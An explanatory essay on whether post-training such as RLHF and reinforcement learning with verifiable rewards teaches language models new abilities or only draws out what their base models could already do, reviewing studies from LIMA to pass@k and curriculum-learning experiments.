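Suppose a user asks an untuned model and a tuned model how much change is left from £5 after buying 12 pencils at three for 40p. The untuned model repeats the question, digresses about whether the price includes tax, works out that four sets of pencils cost £1.60, gives the change as £3.40 and then starts a new exercise about rulers. The tuned model thanks the user and sets out two numbered steps, but it multiplies 40p by 12 instead of by 4 and gives the change as 20p.

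Readers who check the sum will prefer the rambling answer, but those in a hurry may well prefer the tidy one. One answer could be luck, so suppose a tester gives 100 such sums to the untuned model and three tuned versions. The figures are invented.

| Model | Right answers | Tidy answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 40 | 10 |
| Tidier only | 40 | 95 |
| Tidier and more accurate | 75 | 95 |
| Tidier but less accurate | 25 | 95 |

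Raters who don't check the arithmetic might prefer all three tuned models to the untuned one by similar margins, so win rates can't be used to distinguish them. Someone who thinks tuning changed only manner expects the "tidier only" result and does not count it as a gain in ability. Someone who thinks tuning elicits ability the model already had expects the "tidier and more accurate" result, and expects a good enough prompt to bring the untuned model close to 75. A company selling the model might count even "tidier only" as a real improvement, because customers don't get an answer if they can't find the £3.40 in a rambling reply.

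### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known statement of this view is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues, a team based mostly at Meta, proposed in *LIMA* in May 2023. It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that "alignment teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, a base model can already produce every kind of text found on the web, and tuning makes it produce the kind that looks like a helpful reply.

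Someone can accept this wording and still think that tuning makes models more accurate. The same paper describes tuning as a way to "expose" knowledge and capabilities, which sounds like elicitation. But people often cite the hypothesis for the stronger claim that tuning changes only style.

Zhou and colleagues predicted that if tuning mostly teaches a style, a small set of examples should be enough. To test this, they fine-tuned LLaMA, Meta's base model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompts with carefully chosen answers, without preference data or reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from websites, including the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and the how-to site wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the others themselves. They wanted varied prompts but answers in a uniform style, so they filtered out Stack Exchange answers that were too short or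 used the word "I". The wikiHow articles were only a fifth of the examples but nearly half of the text, because they were so long.

Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, called LIMA, with five others on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and preferred GPT-4's in the other 57%. By the same ratings, LIMA did at least as well as Claude in 46% of cases, Google's chatbot Bard in 58%, and text-davinci-003, the OpenAI model most closely related to ChatGPT, in 65%.

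The striking result against text-davinci-003 doesn't isolate the effect of tuning, because LIMA and text-davinci-003 had different base models. To isolate it, Zhou and colleagues tuned LIMA's base model, LLaMA, on the 52,000 examples used for Alpaca, Stanford's cheap imitation of an OpenAI model. Raters tended to prefer LIMA, which was tuned on about a fiftieth as many examples. In further experiments with a smaller LLaMA, filtering the training answers for quality and style raised the average score by half a point on a six-point scale, while using up to 16 times as many examples from the same source did not raise it.

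This is good evidence that a developer needs few examples to make a model's answers attractive. But people or chatbots judged the answers in all these tests, and nobody measured accuracy on tasks with known solutions. The results are therefore equally compatible with a model that only became tidier and one that also became more accurate. The test may also have slightly favored LIMA, because members of the team wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts and acknowledged significant contact with the colleagues who wrote training prompts. The team also said that LIMA was less robust than commercial products, since an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak answer.

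### Counting the words that tuning changes

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence by comparing base and tuned models token by token. They gave a question q to a tuned model and had it write a response, always choosing its most probable token. They then went back through the response and gave the base model the question and the tuned model's text up to each point. This showed how highly the base model ranked the token that the tuned model had chosen next. In symbols, if o_t is the token at position t and o_{<t} is the text before it, the rank is:

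$$
\eta_t = 1 + \#\{\,v : P_{\text{base}}(v \mid q, o_{<t}) > P_{\text{base}}(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\,\}
$$

The symbol # means the number of tokens v to which the base model assigned a higher probability than o_t. A rank of 1 means that the same token was most probable under both models. Lin and colleagues called a position "shifted" if the rank was greater than 3.

The study compared Llama 2, the successor to LLaMA, with its chat version on 1,000 prompts. The two models had the same first choice of token at 77.7% of positions, and the chat model's choice was among the base model's top three at 92.2%. The remaining 7.8% were counted as shifted, and the share was similarly low in two other pairs of models. Most of the shifted tokens concerned style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", while the words that carried the facts were mostly unshifted. In an answer about dogs, for instance,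 the key word "Chihuahua" was also the base model's first choice.

However, the base model had a lot of help in this test, because at every position after the first it was continuing an answer that the tuned model had begun. Lin and colleagues found that the two models differed most near the start of a response and progressively less after that. The first few words often determine whether a model answers a question or adds another question to it, so shifting a few tokens can change whether the user gets an answer.

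A small share of changed tokens can also determine whether an answer is right. A worked solution to an arithmetic problem may contain 100 tokens, 99 of which are the same whether the solver multiplied by 12 or by 4. Two models of quite different ability would probably agree on most of the words in any fluent paragraph, because grammar and context make most words easy to guess. The percentages show that tuning leaves most of a response unchanged, but they are poor evidence of how much ability it adds.

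The researchers also tried prompting models instead of tuning them, a method they called URIAL. Their fixed prompt of about 1,000 tokens described a helpful and honest assistant and gave three example answers in the style of ChatGPT, with a friendly opening, a numbered list where suitable and a short summary. GPT-4 graded the models' answers from 1 to 5 on several qualities. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

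| Model and prompt | Helpfulness | Factual accuracy | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, no examples | 3.05 | 3.14 | 162 |
| Untuned, plainly written examples | 3.32 | 3.56 | 87 |
| Untuned, URIAL prompt | 4.22 | 4.16 | 200 |
| Chat version, tuned with RLHF | 4.10 | 4.26 | 247 |

The prompt worked even better with stronger base models. With it, the untuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 averaged 4.74 across all the qualities graded, slightly above its chat version at 4.67 and close to gpt-3.5-turbo at 4.75. One well-written prompt can evidently get much of what readers like about an assistant from a base model.

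The scores for factual accuracy are harder to interpret. Changing the prompt from plain examples to URIAL raised the score from 3.56 to 4.16, although the model's parameters stayed the same. The new prompt may have drawn out more of the model's knowledge, as the elicitation view would predict, or GPT-4 may have given higher scores to more polished answers, as the manner view would predict. Lin and colleagues found that human raters agreed with GPT-based judgments 87.8% of the time, but people may also mistake polish for accuracy. The researchers thought that tuning might still be necessary for tasks such as coding and mathematics.

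### Cheap imitations of ChatGPT

Alpaca had roughly tied with the OpenAI model it imitated, and other groups soon made similar claims. Vicuna's developers put its quality at 90% of ChatGPT's. Many people in the industry began to think that companies that kept their models private would soon have no advantage over anyone who could copy the models' outputs.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by building their own imitations of ChatGPT at the University of California, Berkeley. They fine-tuned base models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT responses collected from public sources, including about 50,000 conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT. The results surprised them at first. The imitations stayed on task, while the untuned models often failed to follow instructions. About 70 crowd workers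 compared the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated around 70% of the best imitation's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

However, the imitations did no better than their base models on any of the researchers' tests with right and wrong answers, and training on more conversations did not help. They did worse on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. The table also includes models trained on about 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions.

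| Model | Untuned | Tuned on ChatGPT conversations | Tuned on short factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Exact-match scoring penalizes chatty answers, which may explain some of the drop in score after training on conversations. But ChatGPT is also chatty, and it scored far higher, at 31.

The imitations learned ChatGPT's style well. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, untuned LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time. The most heavily trained imitation did so 81% of the time, nearly matching the 83% for a second response from ChatGPT itself. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one case, ChatGPT and the best imitation both explained the difference between two algorithms with an overview, a list and a summary. ChatGPT's explanation was mostly correct, but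 the researchers marked the imitation's as completely inaccurate.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that crowd workers without expert knowledge or much time miss such errors. The same problem affects public leaderboards that rank chatbots by votes. GPT-4 showed the same trends when used as a judge, so replacing people with a model did not solve the problem.

The imitation study is the clearest demonstration that manner alone can win over raters, but it does not show that ChatGPT's advantage over GPT-3 was only one of manner. The imitations were built on LLaMA, a weaker base model than ChatGPT's, and lacked knowledge that ChatGPT had. That they copied ChatGPT's manner without its ability is compatible with ChatGPT having both.

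The results for short factual questions even support the view that fine-tuning elicits knowledge a model already has. Training on six thousand brief answers raised the larger model's score by seven points, although those answers are unlikely to have contained many of the facts in the test. The training probably taught the model to answer in the expected few words and to use facts it had already learned. Gudibande and colleagues themselves describe fine-tuning as a lightweight way to train a model to extract its own knowledge.

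### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 before and after RLHF on multiple-choice questions from exams written for people, including university entrance tests. The two versions did equally well on average, and OpenAI concluded that the model's exam abilities seemed to come mainly from pretraining.

The exam prompts included worked examples with explanations, which remove most of the advantage that tuning gives someone who just types a question. The result is strong evidence that RLHF did not teach GPT-4 law or chemistry, but the superficial alignment hypothesis and the elicitation view both predict that. The result doesn't show how often the base model would have answered an ordinary user correctly. The comparison used only multiple-choice questions, so it also doesn't cover the written parts of the exams.

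Post-training also made GPT-4's confidence less reliable. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. On a subset of MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, the base model was highly calibrated and the post-trained model significantly less so. Raters reading the model's answers would not notice this, because the measure uses the probabilities it assigns to the options A to D, not the text it writes. Calibration matters to a company that wants people to check only the doubtful answers.

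On TruthfulQA, the set of questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-4's base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but after RLHF it did much better. If tuning had changed only the tone of the answers, accuracy should have stayed about the same. One explanation is that a base model predicts what people usually write, including popular errors, and that RLHF made the model favour what it had learned was true. But OpenAI did not check whether the questions were in its RLHF data, so some of the improvement may come from having seen them.

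### Replies to the hypothesis

LIMA's results had suggested that more examples of the same kind bring little benefit. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, argued that this was because Zhou and colleagues had measured the wrong thing. They fine-tuned models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of a single kind of task, such as mathematics or coding, and scored them on standard tests. Accuracy P kept rising with the number of examples D, roughly in line with a power law:

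$$
P \propto D^{1/b}
$$

Here b is a constant for each model and task, so every doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by the same factor, 2^(1/b). If b were 5, each doubling would raise accuracy by about 15% of its current value. The law can't hold forever, since accuracy can't exceed 100%, but it held over the range tested.

The researchers also sorted the models' mistakes by type. On GSM8K, a test of school-level math word problems, formatting errors fell quickly with the first 100 examples and then levelled off, much as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts. Reasoning errors kept falling as the researchers added more data, so a model that formatted its answers well after 100 examples could still get better at reasoning.

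The researchers then compared two versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, one tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 mathematics problems. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, judged which answers were better.

| Result on GSM8K | Tuned on LIMA's examples | Tuned on mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| Comparisons won | 84.4% | 0.24% |

This is the invented pencil example on a large scale. The model trained on mathematics was 31.8 percentage points more accurate than the other, so it must have been right where the other was wrong on at least 31.8% of the questions. It won or tied on at most 15.6%, so the judge preferred a wrong answer to a right one on at least 16% of the questions. On another task, which required combining several facts, the judge did favour the more accurate model, so style does not always outweigh accuracy.

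Two of the three researchers worked at Scale AI, which sells training data, and the third did the work there, so the company had an interest in the finding that more data helps. Some of the tests, including those in mathematics, also came from the same collections as the training examples, which makes improvement easiest. Even so, better manner alone should not steadily reduce reasoning errors. The results are evidence against the claim that tuning changes only style, but they don't show that the models learned to reason from these examples. Raghavendra and colleagues allow that a model may instead have learned to apply its reasoning effectively, which would be elicitation. Their experiments used supervised fine-tuning, as LIMA did, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers may work differently.

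Another reply is that giving good answers reliably is itself an ability. LIMA's 1,000 training examples contained no conversations, and when the researchers chatted with the model, 15 of its 42 replies failed to do what they had asked. After they retrained it with 30 conversations added to the data, only one reply in 46 failed. Zhou and colleagues took this as a sign that the ability to converse came from pretraining, because 30 examples could hardly have taught it. A user would more naturally say that the model had gained the ability to hold a conversation.

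The disagreement is partly about the word "ability". Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose a definition that would settle some of it. A model has a capability, they argue, only if its performance stays well above a baseline when the question or prompt changes slightly. By that standard, the original GPT-3 lacked the ability to do the tasks it mostly failed unless the prompt ended with the word "Answer". The definition also suggests that a fairer test of tuning would compare average accuracy across many ordinary wordings, rather than give the base model its best prompt.

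The same researchers at Virginia Tech, Amazon and the University of North Carolina ran one of the more direct recent tests of where the ability comes from. They compared the activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, of a small base model with those of its post-trained version. The average difference gave them a direction that seemed to correspond to doing mathematics well. They translated this direction into the internal space of a larger base model and added it at each layer while that model worked on problems, without training it. On a set of mathematics exam questions, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3-14B-Base, which has 14 billion parameters, from 61.1% to 71.3%. Its developers' post-trained version scored 67.8%.

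Accuracy improved, so the change can't be only in presentation. Because the larger model's parameters did not change, it must already have had most of what it needed. This supports hidden ability over a mere change of manner. However, the comparison with the post-trained model slightly favours the adjusted model, because the researchers chose the strength of the adjustment and other settings by trying many combinations on separate development questions.

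The meaning of "base model" has also changed since 2022. Developers now add reasoning problems and question-answering data in an intermediate stage of training, which Balasubramanian and colleagues count as pretraining. A base model from 2026 may therefore have been trained, before post-training, on the kind of task that GPT-3 was first given in instructions from OpenAI's contractors.

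## Whether post-training can teach new abilities

The tuning that produced ChatGPT was short, cheap and guided by contractors' preferences. Some researchers therefore think post-training can do more than ChatGPT showed. In their view, developers can give a model abilities that its base model lacked by training it for much longer on problems whose answers a computer can check.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts with o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Both models write out a long line of reasoning before they answer, and both were much better than earlier chatbots at hard mathematics and programming. The paper credits this advance mainly to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In RLVR, the model writes a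 solution, and a program compares the final answer with the known one or runs the model's code on a set of tests. The reward is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Developers don't have to pay contractors to rank responses, and there is no reward model whose mistakes the training could exploit, so they can train for much longer than OpenAI did in 2022.

Programs that learned Go by playing against themselves found strategies that no person had taught them, and many researchers expected RLVR to help language models do the same. New abilities could plausibly build up in stages. Suppose a solution needs two unusual moves, and the base model makes each of them once in 1,000 attempts. It will make both about once in a million attempts, too rarely for training to find the solution. But if easier problems reward the first move by itself, the model may learn to make it routinely, and will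 then find the full solution about once in 1,000 attempts. Each stage only amplifies what the current model already does, but after many stages the model may do things the original would practically never have done. ChatGPT's tuning was probably too short to show this effect.

### Eliciting and creating

Better scores alone can't show that post-training taught a model a new ability. Suppose two models score roughly zero on a test when they get one try at each problem, and both score 60% after reinforcement learning. Before training, model A solved most of the problems about once in 500 tries, while model B failed every problem in a million tries each. Training made model A reliable at something it could already do, but it gave model B a new ability.

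Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose a way to separate eliciting a capability from creating one. The support of a probability distribution is the set of outcomes with a probability above zero. A language model gives almost every possible text at least a tiny probability, so its support includes nearly everything. Li and Liu use "accessible support" for the behaviours that a model can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling, search and training. In their definition, post-training elicits a capability if it makes behaviours within that set more reliable, and creates one if it adds new behaviours to the set.

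Any claim about whether a model can solve a problem has to include the number of tries it gets. A model that finds a solution once in 10,000 tries on average is unlikely to find it in 100 tries but almost certain to find it in a million. Stating the number of tries also makes it possible to test the claim that tuning "unlocks" ability.

Li and Liu distinguish four regimes:

| Regime | What the base model does | What can make the behaviour reliable |
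|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | Often produces the behaviour, and the training data have plenty of examples | Supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning |
| Tail reweighting | Rarely produces it, but does so within the sampling budget | A signal that picks out the rare successes |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Almost never produces it, because success takes a chain of unlikely steps | Search, rewards for single steps, or tools |
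| Unsupported | Never produces it within any practical budget | New information, such as more pretraining |

Tail reweighting, which makes a model's rare correct solutions more common, is the easiest change to mistake for creation because it can raise a score enormously. At a barrier, correct solutions are too rare to find by sampling whole attempts. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, it will complete the solution about once in 10 billion attempts. A trainer who can check every step, and let the model continue only from correct ones, needs about ten tries per step, or 100 in total. Li and Liu count this as creation because the trainer changed how the model arrives at solutions and did not just reward those it already wrote. The boundary between a tail and a barrier is still a matter of degree, since it depends on how many attempts the trainer's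 budget allows.

In this scheme, the training method alone doesn't determine whether a model gains a new ability. Supervised fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model may create an ability, and reinforcement learning that stays close to the base model may only elicit one the model already has. Li and Liu point out that many comparisons between the two methods are unfair for this reason. They suggest comparing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, so that both methods learn from the same rare successes. They present an argument without experiments and do not offer a single way to measure accessible support.

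### Looking for a better prompt

The easiest test is to search for a prompt that makes the base model perform like the trained one. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that a single word could produce part of the improvement from training. They used RLVR to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, without supervised fine-tuning, then tested it on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. The trained model usually began its answers with "Alright, I have this problem", so the researchers made the base model begin with "Alright" and write the rest itself.

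The researchers also compared the base model's most probable token at each position with the trained model's choice. The two differed at about 4% of positions. The researchers inserted the trained model's token at those positions and let the base model generate the rest. In a further version, they inserted the base model's most probable token at those positions instead.

| Method | Right answers on AIME |
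|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same start, with the base model's favourite token where the two models differ | 14.7% |
| Same start, with the trained model's token where they differ | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The word "Alright" brought out about a third of the gain. It contains no mathematics, so the base model must already have had that ability. Inserting the trained model's tokens recovered about 90% of the gain, although the base model still wrote 96% of the text. This is weaker evidence for elicitation than the 96% suggests, because the few inserted tokens changed the responses a lot. The average response grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, nearly as long as the trained model's. Inserting the base model's own top choices at the same positions worked much less well, so the trained model had learned to make some decisions that the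 base model would not usually make.

Zhang and colleagues also tested power sampling, a method that makes a base model favour responses to which it already assigns high probability, without further training. On MATH-500, an easier test than AIME, it raised the base model's score from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% for the trained model. It brought no consistent gain on AIME. Failures like this are only weak evidence that a base model lacks an ability, because some other prompt or sampling method might have worked.

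### Many tries at the same problem

A tester can also let the base model try each problem many times. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the probability that at least one of k tries succeeds is:

$$
\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k
$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will solve it at least once in 200 tries with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Researchers don't know p, so they draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k samples that include a correct one:

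$$
\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}
$$

They then average this over all the problems in the test. Which of two models scores higher can depend on k. Suppose a base model has a 20% chance of solving each problem on each try, and a trained model always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one try, the trained model leads by 70% to 20%. With ten tries, the base model solves 89% of the problems and the trained model still solves 70%. Training has made the model more useful to anyone who wants one good answer, but it has also left the model unable to solve 30% of the problems, which the base model sometimes solves.

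A large k also gives a model more chances to guess. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would have about a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 tries. Guessing is less of a problem for code, because it is very hard to pass a good set of tests by luck. For mathematics, someone has to read the reasoning behind the rare correct answers to check that they weren't guesses.

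### How much information a gain takes

The amount of training data needed for a gain is another clue to whether the model learned something new. A few examples may be enough to show a model which of its existing abilities to use, as supporters of elicitation argue about LIMA's 1,000 examples. Learning a new ability should usually take more. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a measurement.

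Their measure treats prediction as compression. If a model gives the right answer a probability of one quarter, a program can use the model's predictions to store that answer in 2 bits, and better predictions make it cheaper. The researchers record the cost of each training answer just before the model trains on it, and add up the costs. They then subtract what the same number of new answers would cost with the finished model:

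$$
\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1};\,x_i,y_i) \;-\; n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)
$$

Excess description length (EDL) estimates how much useful information the model has absorbed from the data. Here ℓ is the number of bits needed to encode answer y_i given question x_i, θ_{i−1} is the model's parameters after i − 1 examples, and θ* is its final parameters. L_test is the average number of bits the final model needs per answer on questions it has not seen.

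Suppose two models each train on 1,000 examples, and both begin at 2 bits per answer and end at 0.1. One drops to 0.1 after five examples, so its EDL is 5 × 1.9, or 9.5 bits. The other improves steadily over the whole run and averages 0.95 bits above its final level, so its EDL is about 950 bits. The two models start and end with the same scores, but the slower one needed about 100 times as much information, which suggests its training was teaching it something.

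Donoway and colleagues expect EDL per example to fall steadily with more data when training elicits an ability. When training teaches a new ability, EDL per example may rise at first, because a model may need several pieces of knowledge before any of them helps with new questions. Learning the format of the answers can obscure this pattern, so they recommend scoring only the answer itself. In experiments they summarise from a companion paper, first teaching a model a skill such as multiplication made a later task look like elicitation and cut the information needed for the later task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

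EDL can't yet settle the argument about reasoning models because Donoway and colleagues developed it only for supervised fine-tuning. It also depends on the training algorithm, so researchers have to keep the algorithm fixed when they compare tasks. A small EDL doesn't completely rule out that training taught the model something new. A new rule may be short, and a learner can sometimes work out from one well-chosen example which of many possible rules applies.

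### Base models that caught up

Most of the dispute over RLVR is based on pass@k. It started with a study from Tsinghua University, in which Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained with RLVR. For mathematics, they used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. Most of the trained versions had learned from GSM8K and MATH, two standard collections of mathematics problems, with rewards only for correct answers.

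With one try per problem, the trained models solved more problems than the base models. As the number of tries rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every mathematics test. On a set of problems called Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead with 128 tries. The same pattern appeared in programming and in mathematics with pictures, although the starting models there were instruction-tuned models, not base models. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

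The researchers checked for lucky guesses by reading the model's reasoning. The base model had solved 25 of the hardest GSM8K problems, each in fewer than 5% of its tries, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions was sound. The researchers also gave the base models no worked examples, so the results, if anything, understate what those models could do.

In another experiment, more training seemed to make the narrowing worse. During training on 2,000 competition problems, the model's score with one try on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its score with 256 tries fell. To check whether the trained model had just become too repetitive, Yue and colleagues raised the randomness of its sampling to match the base model's, but it still covered fewer problems.

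*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 29 GSM8K problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose its most probable token. When the base model was given 64 random samples per problem, it solved all 29, and a single sample was correct almost a quarter of the time on average. With only 29 problems tested, up to about a tenth of the problems fixed in this way could still be beyond the base model. Most of the gain from short training came from formatting, but longer training added a modest improvement in reasoning.

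These findings are good evidence that RLVR, as academic groups practised it in 2025, mostly elicited existing abilities. They are weaker evidence about what RLVR can do in principle, because the training sets were small and the runs were short by industrial standards. Yue and colleagues left open whether a much larger effort would eventually overtake the base model. Their claim that the base model could already produce the trained model's lines of reasoning also rests partly on a test of only two problems, in which they measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions.

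Yue and colleagues also found a kind of post-training that did expand the range of problems a model could solve. DeepSeek had fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on long worked solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a technique called distillation. The resulting model stayed clearly above its base model across the whole range of k. Gudibande and colleagues' imitations of ChatGPT had not gained ability in this way, but they had mostly trained on ordinary chatbot conversations, which contain far less worked reasoning. Post-training can therefore teach a model something new if a stronger model supplies it. Researchers still dispute whether reinforcement learning can do so without a stronger model.

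### Results on the other side

The best-known evidence that post-training can teach new abilities comes from ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a 2025 project in which researchers at the chip company Nvidia trained a model for much longer than was usual in academic work. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, cites ProRL as evidence that prolonged training can expand a base model's reasoning, depending on the starting model and the length of the run. If so, Yue and colleagues may have stopped too early to see this effect.

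*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a more deliberate attempt to teach new abilities. The researchers used pass@k to find problems near or beyond the limit of what a base model could solve, gave the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then used reinforcement learning to consolidate what it had learned. Scores rose at both k = 1 and k = 256 for base models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. This is strong evidence that a full post-training programme can create abilities. It is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning alone can do so, because the teacher supplied outside information, as in distillation.

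*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes two experiments that come closer to showing that reinforcement learning can create new abilities without a teacher. In 2025, Yuan and colleagues taught models two functions separately, never showing them combined. Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine them, and the skill carried over to new settings. In 2026, Bansal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to models partway through pretraining, and scores improved at high k as well as at k = 1. When they did supervised fine-tuning first, as most developers do, reinforcement learning tended only to sharpen what the model already did.

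### What the base model already has

Qu, a researcher at Oxford, thinks these results conflict only because the models started with different abilities. She proposes measuring, before training, how often the model already produces a complete solution and whether it can carry out the individual steps when told which one to do. If the model does well on both, reinforcement learning should amplify its existing solutions. A model that knows the steps but can't combine them has a composition problem, and one that lacks the steps will need to learn them in some other way.

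Qu tested this on an artificial task with strings of five digits. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and operation G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Starting from 48213, F gives 82134, and G then gives 12134. Each problem required two to four operations, including at least one F and one G. She took three models with between 1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters and fine-tuned versions of each on different parts of the task. All of them then went through the same 150 rounds of reinforcement learning, which rewarded only fully correct solutions.

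The table shows results for two of the models on 150 problems that she had kept out of training. Every version in the table could do F and G separately without error.

| Model | Examples of combined operations seen beforehand | Pass@1 before and after | Pass@64 before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6% → 45% | 18% → 48% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75% → 99% | 89% → 100% |
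| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% → 48% | 0% → 50% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 55% → 98% | 63% → 99% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 300 | 96% → 99% | 99% → 100% |

Qwen3-1.7B had learned both operations, but it never produced a complete solution and so never earned a reward. After training on 100 examples that combined the operations, it succeeded occasionally, and reinforcement learning then raised the share of problems it solved within 64 tries by 30 points. After 300 examples, it could already solve most of the problems within 64 tries, and reinforcement learning produced a larger gain on single tries. Reinforcement learning therefore expanded the range of problems the model could solve after 100 examples, but after 300 it mostly made the model more reliable.

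Before reinforcement learning, Gemma-3-1B failed all 9,600 attempts at the test problems. Afterwards, it solved about half of the problems. Qu found that, before training, the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries each. If it solved each of the six only once, that is one success in about 21,000 attempts. Reinforcement learning therefore created this ability from the perspective of someone limited to 64 tries per problem, but elicited an existing one for someone who could make and check 128,000 attempts.

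Her measure of individual steps was less predictive. Versions that had seen 300 combined examples but had never practised G by itself solved many problems after reinforcement learning, even though they still failed almost every separate test of G. Qu acknowledges that she has not shown that testing the steps predicts anything that testing full solutions does not. Her models were also small, and the task was much simpler than real mathematics.

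Allen-Zhu's evidence is about what pretraining fails to teach. While at Meta, he pretrained 64 models with up to 8 billion parameters on 1 or 2 trillion tokens and tested them on short puzzles. One puzzle gives the birth years of three people, then introduces three more and states only whose birth year each of them shares. The model has to answer when one of the second three was born. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time, and almost every model scored within five percentage points of that. Only the 8-billion-parameter standard Transformers did better, at about 50%, and they lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements.

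Allen-Zhu argues that a skill missing at this stage can be hard to add later, and recommends including reasoning examples from early in pretraining. He did not post-train these models, so he relies on his earlier controlled experiments for evidence about that step. In one, a model that had seen only error-free mathematics solutions could not learn to correct mistakes unless fine-tuning lasted about as long as pretraining. He calls training of that length continued pretraining, but people who think post-training can create abilities are talking about very long training. If any run long enough to teach a new skill counts as pretraining, post-training can't teach one by definition.

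His results may also not apply to the base models developers use today. Llama 3.1, released in 2024, was pretrained on about 15 times as much data as his 8-billion-parameter models, and many developers now add reasoning problems before post-training. Allen-Zhu also notes that models reason about stored facts more easily after writing them out, so post-training may help a model answer the birth-year puzzle by teaching it to write down the connecting step.

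### ChatGPT's own training

The evidence from reasoning models doesn't much change how we should understand ChatGPT. InstructGPT's tuning was small and kept the model close to its starting point, and GPT-3 could already produce much of what customers wanted with some help. Li and Liu say that instruction following, formatting and style can often fall under demonstration-covered elicitation, which seems to best describe most of what the tuning did. Some of the rest was probably tail reweighting.

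Post-training probably drew out abilities GPT-3 already had, but the published comparisons with InstructGPT can't confirm this because they compared only one response from each model at a time. OpenAI could have had GPT-3 write 64 responses to each request, using its best prompt, and asked one group of contractors to choose the best. A second group could then have compared that response with a single one from InstructGPT. If the second group had usually rated GPT-3's response at least as highly, this would have shown that GPT-3 could already produce good answers.

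ChatGPT's tuning had little effect on measured ability, but this doesn't show that post-training can never add much. Likewise, even if o1 and DeepSeek-R1 did gain new abilities from reinforcement learning, ChatGPT may not have gained any from the much smaller amount used to train it.

### An experiment that could decide it

To settle whether reinforcement learning can create abilities without a teacher, researchers would need a base model whose pretraining data they can inspect, and new kinds of problem that the data don't contain, with answers too long to guess. Before training, they would fix a budget for trying prompts and samples, measure the base model within it, and publish their predictions, much as Qu recommends. To find out where the base model gets stuck, they would also use her method of giving it the first few steps of a correct solution and seeing whether it can finish.

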